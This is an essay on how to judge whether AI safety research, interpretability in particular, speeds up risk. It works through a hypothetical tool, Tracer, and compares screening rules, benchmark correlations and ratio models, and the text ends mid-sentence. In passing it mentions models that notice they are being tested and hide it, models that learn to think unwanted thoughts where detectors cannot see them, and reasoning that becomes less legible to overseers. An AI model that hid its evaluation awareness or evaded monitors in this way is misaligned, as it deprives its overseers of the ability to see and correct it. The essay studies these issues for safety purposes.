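# Rules or Estimates: How to Judge Whether a Research Project Accelerates Risk

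## What it means for a safety project to accelerate risk

Safety research aims to make a technology less dangerous, but some of it also hastens the dangers. Biologists who alter a virus to prepare for a pandemic may show others how to make a more dangerous virus, and computer scientists who study how artificial intelligence (AI) systems work may help others build stronger systems. Researchers, funders and reviewers can decide whether a project does more harm than good in two broad ways. They can apply a screening rule based on a few features of the project, or they can make an explicit estimate that puts numbers on the good and bad effects and compares them.

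In a hypothetical project, four university researchers plan to spend eighteen months building Tracer, a tool that shows what a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) computes between reading a question and writing an answer. A language model's intermediate results are long lists of numbers, called activations, which nobody can read directly. Tracer would turn them into sentences. A safety auditor could then notice when a model is behaving well because it has detected that it is being tested. An engineer at an AI company could use the same sentences to find and remove training examples that don't improve the model, and so train a stronger model for the same money. The researchers want to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, but they do not know whether Tracer would lower or raise it.

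This kind of research is called interpretability, and comparable tools exist. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the AI company Anthropic from two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into text, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped the researchers find cases where the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. The need for such tools has grown since. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human overseer to read. Lindsey is on the team that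 does this research and has an interest in its importance, but OpenAI has reported a similar decline for GPT-6 Astra.

### Differential progress

Such projects are often judged by differential progress, meaning progress that advances safety relative to danger. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on threats to human survival, argues that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential will probably be broken, and that with some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. The paper therefore recommends differential technological development, which means trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines and sensors and delaying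 biological weapons. The paper treats developments that help attack and defence equally as "neutral" for security, or even as an advantage if a responsible country makes them. By this standard, Tracer could have dangerous uses and still pass, provided that it helped safety more.

Later writers emphasize timing. Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, call for changing the order in which technologies are developed to take advantage of how they reduce one another's risks. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on the same principle, points out that there was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long sea voyages, and that the opposite order would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. Sandberg distinguishes defensive technologies and substitutes from safety technologies, which modify the risky technology itself, as carbon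 capture modifies a fossil-fuel power station. Tracer's difficulty begins with its being a safety technology in this sense. Carbon capture makes a power station more acceptable, so its owners may run it for longer.

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds that the definition works well for existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, and badly for the long-run effects of new ones. Many analysts of the American "Star Wars" programme of the 1980s argued that a missile shield, though it looks defensive, would make a country readier to strike first because it would be safe from retaliation. The capacity to retaliate after a nuclear attack can devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter attacks. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep pace with AI, or give companies and governments power over their minds. Geoengineering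 might limit climate change or disrupt the Indian monsoon. Even vaccines can help an attacker who withholds them from the other side, though Nielsen thinks they clearly favour safety. Nielsen has often heard people deny that a case is ambiguous, some because they think the technology is obviously defensive and others because they think it is obviously offensive.

Bostrom's own examples have shifted in the same way. In his 2002 paper, he favours developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) early, partly because it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call this differential progress, and wonders how much the label depends on which danger people are discussing at the time.

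In most of these cases the answer depends on something outside the technology, such as how an adversary reacts or who owns the device. For Tracer, that makes "is interpretability differential progress?" a poor question. A better question, and at least a factual one, is whether a particular tool, with certain users at a certain date, helps auditors more than engineers. Nielsen similarly advises that independent people judge a line of work and reassess it as circumstances change. Funders already spend money on work because it is labelled differential progress, and Nielsen worries that some of that spending will create more problems than it solves.

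### Three routes to harm

Of the ways a safety project can accelerate risk, researchers most often discuss the capabilities externality, the amount by which safety work also makes AI systems more capable in general. Safety and general capabilities are hard to separate. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a unit of an AI safety textbook, gives the example of a more capable language model that avoids harmful answers more reliably but may also deceive people more skilfully.

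The start-up Goodfire is deliberately pursuing what the engineer in the Tracer example does on the side. Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, starts from the fact that a model absorbs everything in its training data. For example, a model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang learns some mathematics but also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire's researchers split the change that such a text would make to the model into labelled parts, and aim to keep the mathematics and discard the slang. The company presents this as a way to give models the right values, but it also expects models to learn from fewer examples and to gain far more from the same computing power. These gains are still mostly forecasts, since Goodfire says its present methods shape only relatively simple behaviours. OpenAI has nevertheless held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition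 or a partnership, according to The Information's November 2026 report *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher quoted in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, expects that interpretability research successful enough to matter for safety will stumble on serious capability improvements first, in which case the harm would come before the benefit. A tool can also speed up the industry without making any model more capable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that opaque models can't be used for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, because the law requires explanations. He counts removing that obstacle as an advantage of interpretability, but someone who thinks the industry is growing too fast would count it as a disadvantage.

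A safety method can be misused even if it doesn't make models more capable. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment methods, the techniques developers use to make a model behave as intended, serve any intention equally well. A method that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. China's internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal. In the United States, Elon Musk's model Grok moved towards Musk's political views, apparently because of edits to the hidden instructions that precede each conversation.

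Every alignment method suppresses something, so Ball and Hackemann concentrate on clear cases of misuse, which violate internationally recognised human rights or serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see what is happening. Their evidence shows that censors use these methods, but it is weaker on how much new research helps them. Keyword lists and hidden instructions are cheap and simple, and a government can also just ban a foreign model, an objection that Ball and Hackemann raise themselves. In Tracer's case, the worry would be that a censor who could see where a model keeps its knowledge of an event would have a better chance of removing it.

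Tracer could also make people feel safer than they are. In the 2025 post *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold a system back until someone solves it. He argues that solving a legible problem therefore brings forward the release of powerful systems, which leaves researchers less time to work on the illegible problems that those leaders overlook. One commenter distrusts any argument that a plainly good change is bad because other people will react badly to it. The reply was that the case against capabilities research often has that form too. Dai also considers AI researcher Paul Christiano's objection that work on legible problems may build the knowledge needed to solve illegible ones. Dai's argument is strongest where leaders really do wait for solutions and the illegible problems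 are grave, but his post offers reasoning rather than data on both points.

People can also take reassurance from a tool that has stopped working. If developers penalise a model whenever a tool detects a bad thought, the model may learn to have the same thought where the tool cannot detect it. The post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* raises this worry about Goodfire, but leaves open whether the company's method differs enough to avoid the problem. Goodfire has some evidence that it does. Its researchers trained a model to make fewer false statements, running their detector on a frozen copy of the model, and the detector still worked on the trained model afterwards. Goodfire also suggests keeping separate sets of tools for training and testing, though it concedes that this is still hypothetical. If the engineer uses Tracer in training, it could become less reliable for the auditor.

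### Bad effects, net harm and uselessness

A project has a bad effect if it raises risk in at least one way. It is net harmful if it leaves expected risk, meaning the possible harms weighted by their probability, higher than if nobody had done it. A rule against all bad effects would stop nearly every safety project, including Tracer. Ball and Hackemann distinguish the two. They document harm from alignment methods but still reject a halt to alignment research. Their reasons are that badly aligned chatbots have figured in several reported suicides, that models without safeguards would help criminals and terrorists, and that the stakes rise as AI systems act with less supervision. They weigh these harms by judgement, without assigning numbers.

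Calling a project useless is different from saying it accelerates risk. If Tracer produced sentences that had nothing to do with the model's computation, and everyone noticed, risk would stay the same and the loss would be eighteen months of work. When Dai writes that work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value", he is making two criticisms. A low-value project should lose its funding to a better one, while a project of negative value should get no funding even if no better one exists. A useless tool can also be net harmful if people trust it, because meaningless sentences from Tracer would give auditors false reassurance.

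### What would have happened anyway

Net harm involves a comparison with a world in which the project never took place. Counterfactual impact is the difference between those two worlds. Suppose that:

With the project, Tracer comes out in January 2028.
Without it, another group releases an equivalent tool in July 2028.

The counterfactual impact is then six months of earlier access and whatever good and harm those months bring, not everything people ever do with the tool. Replaceability, the degree to which others would have produced the same result soon anyway, is high here. If the nearest rival were ten years behind, it would be low, and the four researchers would be responsible for far more of what followed.

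High replaceability reduces both a project's benefit and its harm, so it can't show alone which is larger. But some uses of a tool may be more replaceable than others. AI companies have a commercial motive to find shortcuts in training and might soon have found the same ones without Tracer, while auditors might have waited years for a similar tool. In that case, the project would mostly add safety. If the companies would have waited years and the auditors would not, it would mostly add capability.

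A commenter on Dai's post thinks its argument also rests on replaceability, and points to a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris imagines a company that is about to deploy a transformative system, and assumes that it handles safety as sensibly as it can. He then asks what technical research done today would still improve the company's plan. Research that the company would have done itself by the time it was ready to deploy doesn't count.

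### Starting, funding and publishing

"Should this project go ahead?" can refer to at least three decisions, which different people make at different times. The four researchers decide whether to start. They know least at that stage, and the alternative is whatever else they would do with the eighteen months. A funder decides whether to pay for the project. If the team can easily find the money elsewhere, a refusal changes little about Tracer, and the funder's main effect comes from how it spends the money instead.

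By the time of publication, the tool exists and its makers have tested it, so they can check some of what they could only guess at the start. They can publish everything, describe the results but withhold the code, or give the tool to selected auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a fairly open approach and released their training code along with trained versions for popular open models. This helps outside researchers check and extend the work, but it also lets anyone else use it. Publication is the hardest of the three decisions to undo. Bostrom observed that once many people share a secret or a technology, it becomes extremely difficult to stop it from spreading further.

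The answers can therefore differ. Tracer might be worth building for private use in audits but not worth publishing. A funder might reasonably decline a project that its team is right to pursue, because another project needs the money more. The decisions also constrain each other. If the university requires open publication or the team expects a leak, deciding to start the project largely amounts to deciding to publish it.

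### From screening rules to explicit estimates

The methods for making any of these decisions form a range, with the screening rule at one end. A screening rule, also known as a heuristic or rule of thumb, settles or escalates a case based on a few features, without adding up its effects. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* lists several for people in that field, from least to most nuanced. The simplest is to choose a safer topic, one without applications to AI capabilities. Applied strictly, this rule would quickly end Tracer because the engineer's use is obvious, and the auditor's use would never be considered.

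A checklist covers more factors, which might include who would want the tool, whether its makers can limit access, and how soon a rival would build the same thing. The user still has to decide what a mixed set of answers means. A score adds points to the answers so that a reviewer can rank Tracer against other proposals. But points are not units of risk, and the top-ranked project can still be net harmful if all the proposals are bad.

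An explicit estimate has to express the effects in a common unit, such as a change in the probability of catastrophe or months of progress gained and lost. For Tracer, it would need figures for how much sooner the tool arrives, how much more auditors catch, how much faster companies train their models, and how likely censorship and misplaced trust are. Few of these figures are easy to get, but a critic can see and dispute each one.

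A method's wording does not always show how much it relies on rules or estimates. Bostrom offers a "rule of thumb" to maximise the probability that humanity avoids existential disaster, but anyone applying it to Tracer would first have to estimate probabilities. A screening rule may also rest on an estimate that someone made years earlier when choosing its threshold. Reviewers can also use the methods in sequence, first applying a rule to pick out the few projects that need attention, then making estimates only for those.

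## Rules of thumb and checklists for AI safety projects

Researchers who worry about speeding up AI have proposed several screening rules for projects like Tracer. Four of these rules, all from 2022 and 2023, range from a near-ban on acceleration to a case-by-case judgement about publishing. In 2024, some of the same researchers tried to replace such judgements with measurement.

### Conjecture's burden of proof

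*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, proposes the strictest of the four. It addresses people who see more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks but doesn't pursue the goals they intended. Conjecture argues that, for these people, speeding up public progress towards AGI is obviously bad. It accepts that there may be exceptions, just as stealing is sometimes necessary, but says the case for one "should be overwhelming", not merely convincing.

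Conjecture gives three reasons for setting such a high standard. First, capabilities work brings investment, publications and prestige, so people will find arguments for it faster than arguments against it, and a plausible argument in its favour is weak evidence. Second, a single group can advance capabilities without asking anyone else, so more groups will probably do so than is ideal. Third, progress compounds, so a small advance now may bring dangerous systems much sooner.

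On these grounds, Conjecture rejects two common excuses. The first is replaceability, the claim that someone else would make the same advance anyway. Conjecture replies that few researchers work at the frontier, and that what seems obvious to one of them may not be obvious to the rest. If every alignment researcher relied on this excuse, their small accelerations would add up. The second excuse is that researchers should close any "overhang", the gap between what existing models could do and what people have so far got them to do, so that a sudden jump doesn't surprise the world. Conjecture sees no clear difference between closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture says the technique stayed within a small circle around the game AI Dungeon for a few years, and that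 progress was much slower as a result. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the technique caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that any delay made almost no difference.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, challenged most of this in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. He said the incentives that Conjecture described did not match his experience at DeepMind or at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He expected many alignment researchers to be swayed more by things like discomfort at contributing to a problem that could end humanity, or peer pressure to work on safety rather than capabilities. He added that safety researchers could read whole essays in favour of slowing AI down, while the only arguments addressed to them for advancing capabilities were a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment by Shah himself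 and one other short post.

Conjecture answered that alignment researchers are part of the wider world, care about status and often work for AI companies. Shah pointed out that these researchers believe in a 10% risk of catastrophe because of arguments from their own community that the rest of the world considers foolish, so their community evidently influences them more than the wider world does. He would have accepted a narrower warning, that researchers should suspect themselves of bias if the people around them admire capabilities work. Neither side had much evidence beyond its own experience. The narrower warning is easier to defend, and it would apply more to an interpretability team inside an AI company than to Tracer's four university researchers.

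Shah also dislikes burdens of proof in general. He would rather people argue that the harm from faster progress outweighs the benefit of a smaller overhang than assert it and then demand extra scrutiny. He asked for equations with real numbers on compounding, and Christiano contributed a small numerical model to the same discussion. Shah did not answer the premise that one group can act alone. His other objections don't undermine it either, because it doesn't depend on anyone having bad motives.

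The rule is narrower than its opening suggests. Conjecture said in the discussion that it was most concerned about people who push capabilities on purpose and justify this as helping alignment. Conjecture relies on a secrecy policy for the accidental side effects of safety work.

### Soares's closed network

Nate Soares would restrict who learns of a result, but not the research itself. He supports interpretability research, but asks researchers not to publish a finding if it could significantly advance the most capable AI systems. They would share such findings freely within a network of people from several organisations who have committed not to use them to build stronger AI. Ideally, the commitment would last until humanity understands intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely.

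It is difficult to decide when the field should stop sharing its work openly. Soares expects the capability gains to come before the safety benefits, so the field would have to stop sharing before it succeeds. If it did so too early, it would stop growing, and he thinks growth is important. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not yet close to dangerous insights. But he offers no test for when it is close, or for what counts as a significant advance, and he leaves the trade-off to the researchers. He also thinks that anyone who wants more secrecy should first push for it in the capabilities research that other people publish openly.

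A network of this kind needs members who trust one another. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) collected opinions from several researchers in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* One of them, Lucius Bushnaq, noted that organisations had hardly any infrastructure for talking to each other securely. Bushnaq suggested confidentiality agreements, or at least promises of honour, and wanted researchers to set them up early because doing it later might waste time when it is most precious.

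Secrecy also slows the improvement of interpretability tools. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one participant quotes the blogger 1a3orn, who compares these tools to cars, guns and software libraries. Those improved through thousands of small changes by the people who used them. If interpretability needs one big insight, a closed group might find it, but if it needs an excellent software package that everyone uses, secrecy does far more damage. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for a world where anyone can easily look inside a model. This is a rough explicit estimate, and Soares would presumably dispute its terms, because he doubts that public sharing would improve the odds of success enough to make up for the lost time.

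### Hendrycks and Mazeika's checklist

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a checklist that researchers fill in for their own papers. The checklist doesn't forbid or hide anything. Six of its fifteen items concern the capabilities externality, which Hendrycks and Mazeika explain by comparing two ways to improve a safety score. A researcher can raise the score without changing the model's general abilities, or can raise both, in which case the effect on overall safety is unclear.

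Two of the six items need a written answer. The first is "How does this improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?" The second, labelled "red teaming", makes authors name a way in which their work could hasten capabilities or existential risks. The other four are boxes, which authors tick if their work:

- advances tasks that belong to "usual capabilities research";
- helps with general goals, from a list of about twenty that includes prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning and helpfulness;
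- concerns an ability that general intelligence or education strongly predicts in people;
- improves safety alongside, or by means of, progress in other capabilities or in the study of AI.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call a tick in the first box "some evidence—though not decisive evidence" against a project, and treat the others similarly. A tick shows that an effect exists, but not how large it is. A tool that saves AI companies a few dollars gets the same tick as one that halves the cost of training. Even a large effect on capabilities might be worth accepting if the effect on safety were larger. The list of general goals is so long that most useful work in machine learning could get a tick in that box.

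One of their worked examples is a set of 25 text adventure games, which they and others had built to test whether AI agents behave morally. To finish their experiments in reasonable time, the builders sped up text generation with the language model GPT-2 in a popular software library. The sheet lists this under red teaming as a contribution to capabilities research, though few people would have cancelled the games for that reason.

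An empty box doesn't show that a project won't accelerate risk, either. Hendrycks and Mazeika leave the boxes empty for a paper on adversarial training, which exposes a model during training to images that an attacker has altered to fool it. The method lowers ordinary accuracy and makes training more expensive, so it looks like pure safety work. They add that other researchers later used adversarial training to improve language models, but they don't count this because it was not part of the original paper. Someone judging the whole line of research, or trying to predict its uses, might well count it.

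For better evidence, Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure how their method changes both a safety score and a general capabilities score, such as image recognition accuracy. This measures the project itself, but researchers can do it only once the method exists. The results can therefore help them decide whether to publish the work, but not whether to start it.

### Hobbhahn and Chan's case-by-case test

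Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan have the loosest rule. They conclude that there is no general answer on whether to publish work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute. The decision depends on how easily a piece of work advances alignment compared with how easily it advances capabilities. They recommend first showing work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people, and say authors can publish the rest widely. There are also intermediate options, such as posting on an alignment forum. A high share of readers there care about safety, while most readers of a conference paper are more interested in performance.

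To help authors judge a project's potential, Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways interpretability can raise capabilities. A finding might improve models directly, although they knew of no case where an attempt to make a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. A finding might also inspire other people. Two capabilities papers had cited Anthropic's research on "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in a text, as a core motivation. Or a tool might speed up engineers' trial and error in improving models, as in the Tracer example. As a rough guide, they consider fundamental insights into neural networks the riskiest, techniques for detecting something inside a model less risky, and further examples of a known finding only very slightly risky.

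They also warn against learning too much from experience. A few findings have most of the impact, so an author who has published five minor results without harm should not conclude that a major one will be harmless too. But beginners need not worry, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to cause much harm.

The test has a weakness, which Hobbhahn and Chan partly concede. They think it likely that an interpretability tool's potential to advance capabilities is proportional to its usefulness for alignment. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argued more strongly that the two belong to "one tech tree", much as the same physics leads to reactors and bombs. The commenter thought researchers would often learn whether an insight had helped alignment or capabilities more only years after publishing it. If the ratio between the two hardly varies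 between projects, or if nobody can see it in advance, researchers can't use it to sort projects. They could still sort projects by the strength of their tools, but would then hold back the tools that auditors need most.

Another participant thought publishing interpretability results was plainly right. Far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so publishing should help interpretability more. Similarly, a physicist with a specific reason to fear that a result would help build a bomb should keep it secret, but one who withholds everything because it might vaguely help achieves almost nothing.

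The historical record could help settle this, but people read it differently. Some papers have drawn on interpretability work, including one that introduced a model design called H3. A reader commenting on *Interpretability externalities case study* argues that such papers have led to no real capability advances, and certainly none that lasted as models grew. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, instead credits "numerous fundamental improvements" to the study of attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to each other. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the Stanford post counts informal analysis as interpretability. The record is also changing. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that the lack of gains might only reflect poor tools, and Goodfire has since used what it finds inside models as a reward in training them.

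Some of the researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted would consider the risk when choosing a project, before deciding whether to publish. Neel Nanda thinks that most research that would directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing, so the choice of project matters more than the choice of venue. He considers "do no harm" an unrealistic standard and indirect effects too hard to track, but he thinks it is useful to ask whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. Stephen Casper advises that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it.

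### Measuring instead of judging

Hendrycks and Mazeika later joined a larger group that distrusted verbal arguments of this kind. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out arguments for and against several fields of AI safety, found that these arguments predicted little, and turned to statistics. Safetywashing means presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety. To find out where this could happen, they tested whether models that do well on safety benchmarks (standard tests with scores) are simply the more capable models.

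They first needed one number for general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and arranged them in a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. With those weights written as *PC₁*, the capability score of model *i* is:

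Capabilities scoreᵢ = (*B* · *PC₁*)ᵢ

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Among the models whose scores the paper lists, it ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher is safer, so a negative correlation means more capable models do worse on safety. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

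| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
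| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just echo the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

The table includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues therefore want the makers of new safety benchmarks to report this correlation, and developers to stop citing highly correlated benchmarks as proof of safety.

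These figures describe benchmarks, so they aren't enough to judge a particular project. TruthfulQA's correlation of 81.2% arises because the 26 models differ in size, data and training, and the bigger and better-trained ones tend to avoid misconceptions. If a team raises a model's TruthfulQA score, the correlation doesn't show how they did it. They may have taught the same model to reject popular myths without changing its mathematics and coding abilities, or they may have trained a larger model.

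The paper's results on calibration illustrate the difference. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models because it also depends on accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error has a correlation of only 20.1%. Yet Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers use it to compare techniques on a single model, so a score that is misleading across models can still work well for judging one project.

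A low correlation with capability scores doesn't show that a project is safe, either. A team could make a model more resistant to jailbreaks, which the capability score doesn't predict, and also publish a faster way of training models. A high correlation suggests that companies will improve the safety property anyway by building bigger models. A project that improves it slightly sooner may then achieve little, which is a reason to call it useless, not harmful. Ren and colleagues worry that a rule like "hold the model fixed" won't last, because researchers in one field drifted away from measures that controlled for capability. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but an individual team can still hold its own model fixed.

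Follow-up work has made even the correlations look less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models read records of what agents did and decide which were unsafe. The score's correlation with general knowledge is 0.71 (71% in the earlier notation) when it covers both safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it covers only how often the model recognises harmless ones. With only nine models, the second figure had been 0.85. The researchers also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which disappeared across eighteen. When they drew random sets of seven from the eighteen, a quarter of the sets produced a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive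 or negative.

That is a reason for caution about *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of just eight models acting as agents that operate phones. One of its safety measures has a correlation of 0.906 with general capability, and another only 0.239. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between capability and safety, and gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among both the most capable and the most vulnerable models. It measures capability by the LMArena ranking, in which people vote for the answers they prefer. Ren and colleagues had included an earlier version of that ranking among their safety benchmarks.

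*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than growth in general capability would predict. This is more useful for judging projects than any of the correlations above because it concerns the effect of an intervention, and the Tracer team needs to know the effect of its own work.

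### Tracer under the four rules

The measurements don't cover Tracer, because Ren and colleagues left out transparency research, which lacked established benchmarks. The four rules apply, but they give different results.

| Rule | Start building Tracer? | Publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Yes, if faster AI is only a side effect | Only if the case is overwhelming |
| Soares | Yes | Only within the network, if the gain in capability is significant |
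| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Two of four boxes ticked, no verdict | No verdict, but measure first |
| Hobbhahn and Chan | Not covered | To a few trusted people first, then decide |

Under Conjecture's rule, the result depends on the team's intentions. The four researchers want to help auditors, and the engineer's savings are a by-product, so their project falls outside the rule's main target. If they added a feature for cleaning up training data in the hope that AI companies would adopt Tracer and become safer, they would be pushing capabilities for the sake of alignment and would need an overwhelming case. The rule is harder to apply to publishing, because Conjecture opens by condemning speeding up public progress whatever the motive, and a strict reader would apply that to a release that any engineer can download.

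Soares would welcome the project but worry about releasing the tool. Getting a stronger model for the same money could well be a significant advance, and if it is, only members of the network should get the tool. But many of the auditors who most need Tracer work for the companies that train the most powerful models, and those companies can hardly promise never to use what they learn. If the network excludes these companies, auditors may never use Tracer on the models that matter most, but admitting them would give the tool to the engineer's close colleagues.

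On Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet, the team would tick the box for general goals, because better training data makes training more efficient. It would also tick the last box, because interpretability is part of the study of AI. Under red teaming, it would describe the engineer. After completing the sheet, the researchers would still have to decide, but they would know what to measure. They could train two models on the same budget, one of them on data cleaned with Tracer, and compare their general abilities. They could also have auditors look for cases of a model recognising a test, and count how many they find with and without the tool.

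Tracer detects things inside a model, which Hobbhahn and Chan's guidelines treat as less risky, but it also speeds up engineers' trial and error, which they identify as a route to harm. A trusted group could try the tool to see which effect is larger. The team might then publish what it learned about models that recognise tests and hold back the code that links activations to training examples.

The rules differ most over the rival group that may release an equivalent tool in July 2028, six months after Tracer. Hobbhahn and Chan compare publishing with what would happen otherwise, so the rival's date counts in favour of publishing. For Soares, the date means that keeping the technique private would withhold it from the engineer for six months at most. Conjecture would not accept the rival's release as an excuse to publish. None of the six items on Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet concerns rivals,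 so the other group's timing would not change the answers.

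## Explicit models of a project's net effect

A tick on Hendrycks and Mazeika's checklist shows that a project advances capabilities, but not by how much. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short forum post, objects to treating dual use as a yes-or-no question. Most alignment techniques bring powerful AI a little closer and also improve the odds that it goes well, so researchers need to compare the sizes of the two effects. Several people have built models to make this comparison. The models are simple enough to check by hand, and their results depend mostly on a few guesses.

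### Carey's ratio

Safety researcher Ryan Carey proposed one of the simplest models in 2022. Let *S* be all the safety work in the world and *K* all the capability work. Carey assumes that AI turns out well if *S*/*K* is above some threshold and badly if below. Nobody knows the threshold, so anything that raises the ratio improves the odds.

Now add a project that contributes *s* units of safety work and *k* units of capability work. It raises the ratio if:

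(*S* + *s*) / (*K* + *k*) > *S* / *K*

Multiplying both sides by *K*(*K* + *k*) gives *KS* + *Ks* > *KS* + *kS*. The term *KS* cancels, which leaves *Ks* > *kS*, or:

*s* / *k* > *S* / *K*

A project therefore helps if its ratio of safety to capability work is higher than the world's, even if it does some capability work.

Carey's example is a project split evenly between safety and capabilities, in a world that devotes 3% of its AI work to safety. The project's ratio of safety to capabilities is 1 and the world's is 3/97, or about 0.031, so the project passes by a factor of 32. It would fail only if more than 97% of its output went to capabilities. Carey concludes that the typical safety researcher should worry a bit less about advancing capabilities and a bit more about advancing safety. He makes an exception for work that might cross the 97% line, such as research into AI that improves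 itself, or a large government AI project started by someone from the safety community.

The limit depends on how people measure the world's effort. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing AI developers, starts by assuming that they use 50% of their computing power for capability research and 5% for safety research. With those figures, a project could devote up to 91% of its output to capabilities.

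One commenter objected that the race between safety and capabilities is not symmetric, because a hundred capabilities researchers could kill everyone before ten thousand safety researchers found a plan to prevent it. Some safety research also ends in a warning that a system isn't safe to build, and people can ignore that warning. Carey could reply that the threshold may be very high, and that raising the ratio would still help. But then a project can pass the test even when the world is far from safe, and its contribution may make no difference.

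In 2015, Gooen and Shovelain had proposed a stricter test than Carey's in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*. They compare a project's ratio of safety to capability research with the ratio of the work remaining in each. In their example, the world is 200 units of research away from AGI and 2,000 units away from knowing how to make it safe, so a project must produce at least ten units of safety research for each unit of capability research. A rat simulation fails because it produces only six, while a mathematics paper passes because it produces eleven. Both would easily pass Carey's test.

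The two tests suit different kinds of uncertainty. If the world keeps spending 3% on safety, it will have done about six units of safety research by the time it has done the 200 units of capability research. If safety needs roughly six units, a small project could determine whether enough gets done, and Carey's comparison with the world's present ratio is the right one. If safety needs 2,000 units, no small project can make a difference unless the rest of the world changes course and produces about ten units of safety for each unit of capability. In that future, the rat simulation would lower the average ratio of safety to capability research. Another commenter on Carey's model similarly argued that researchers should give most weight to the futures in which their work matters, and be more careful about capabilities if they expect those futures to involve a big shift towards safety.

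### Christiano's product

Carey's model treats a given percentage of capability progress as exactly as bad as the same percentage of safety progress is good. Christiano's model, which he posted in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, drops that assumption. It has three parameters:

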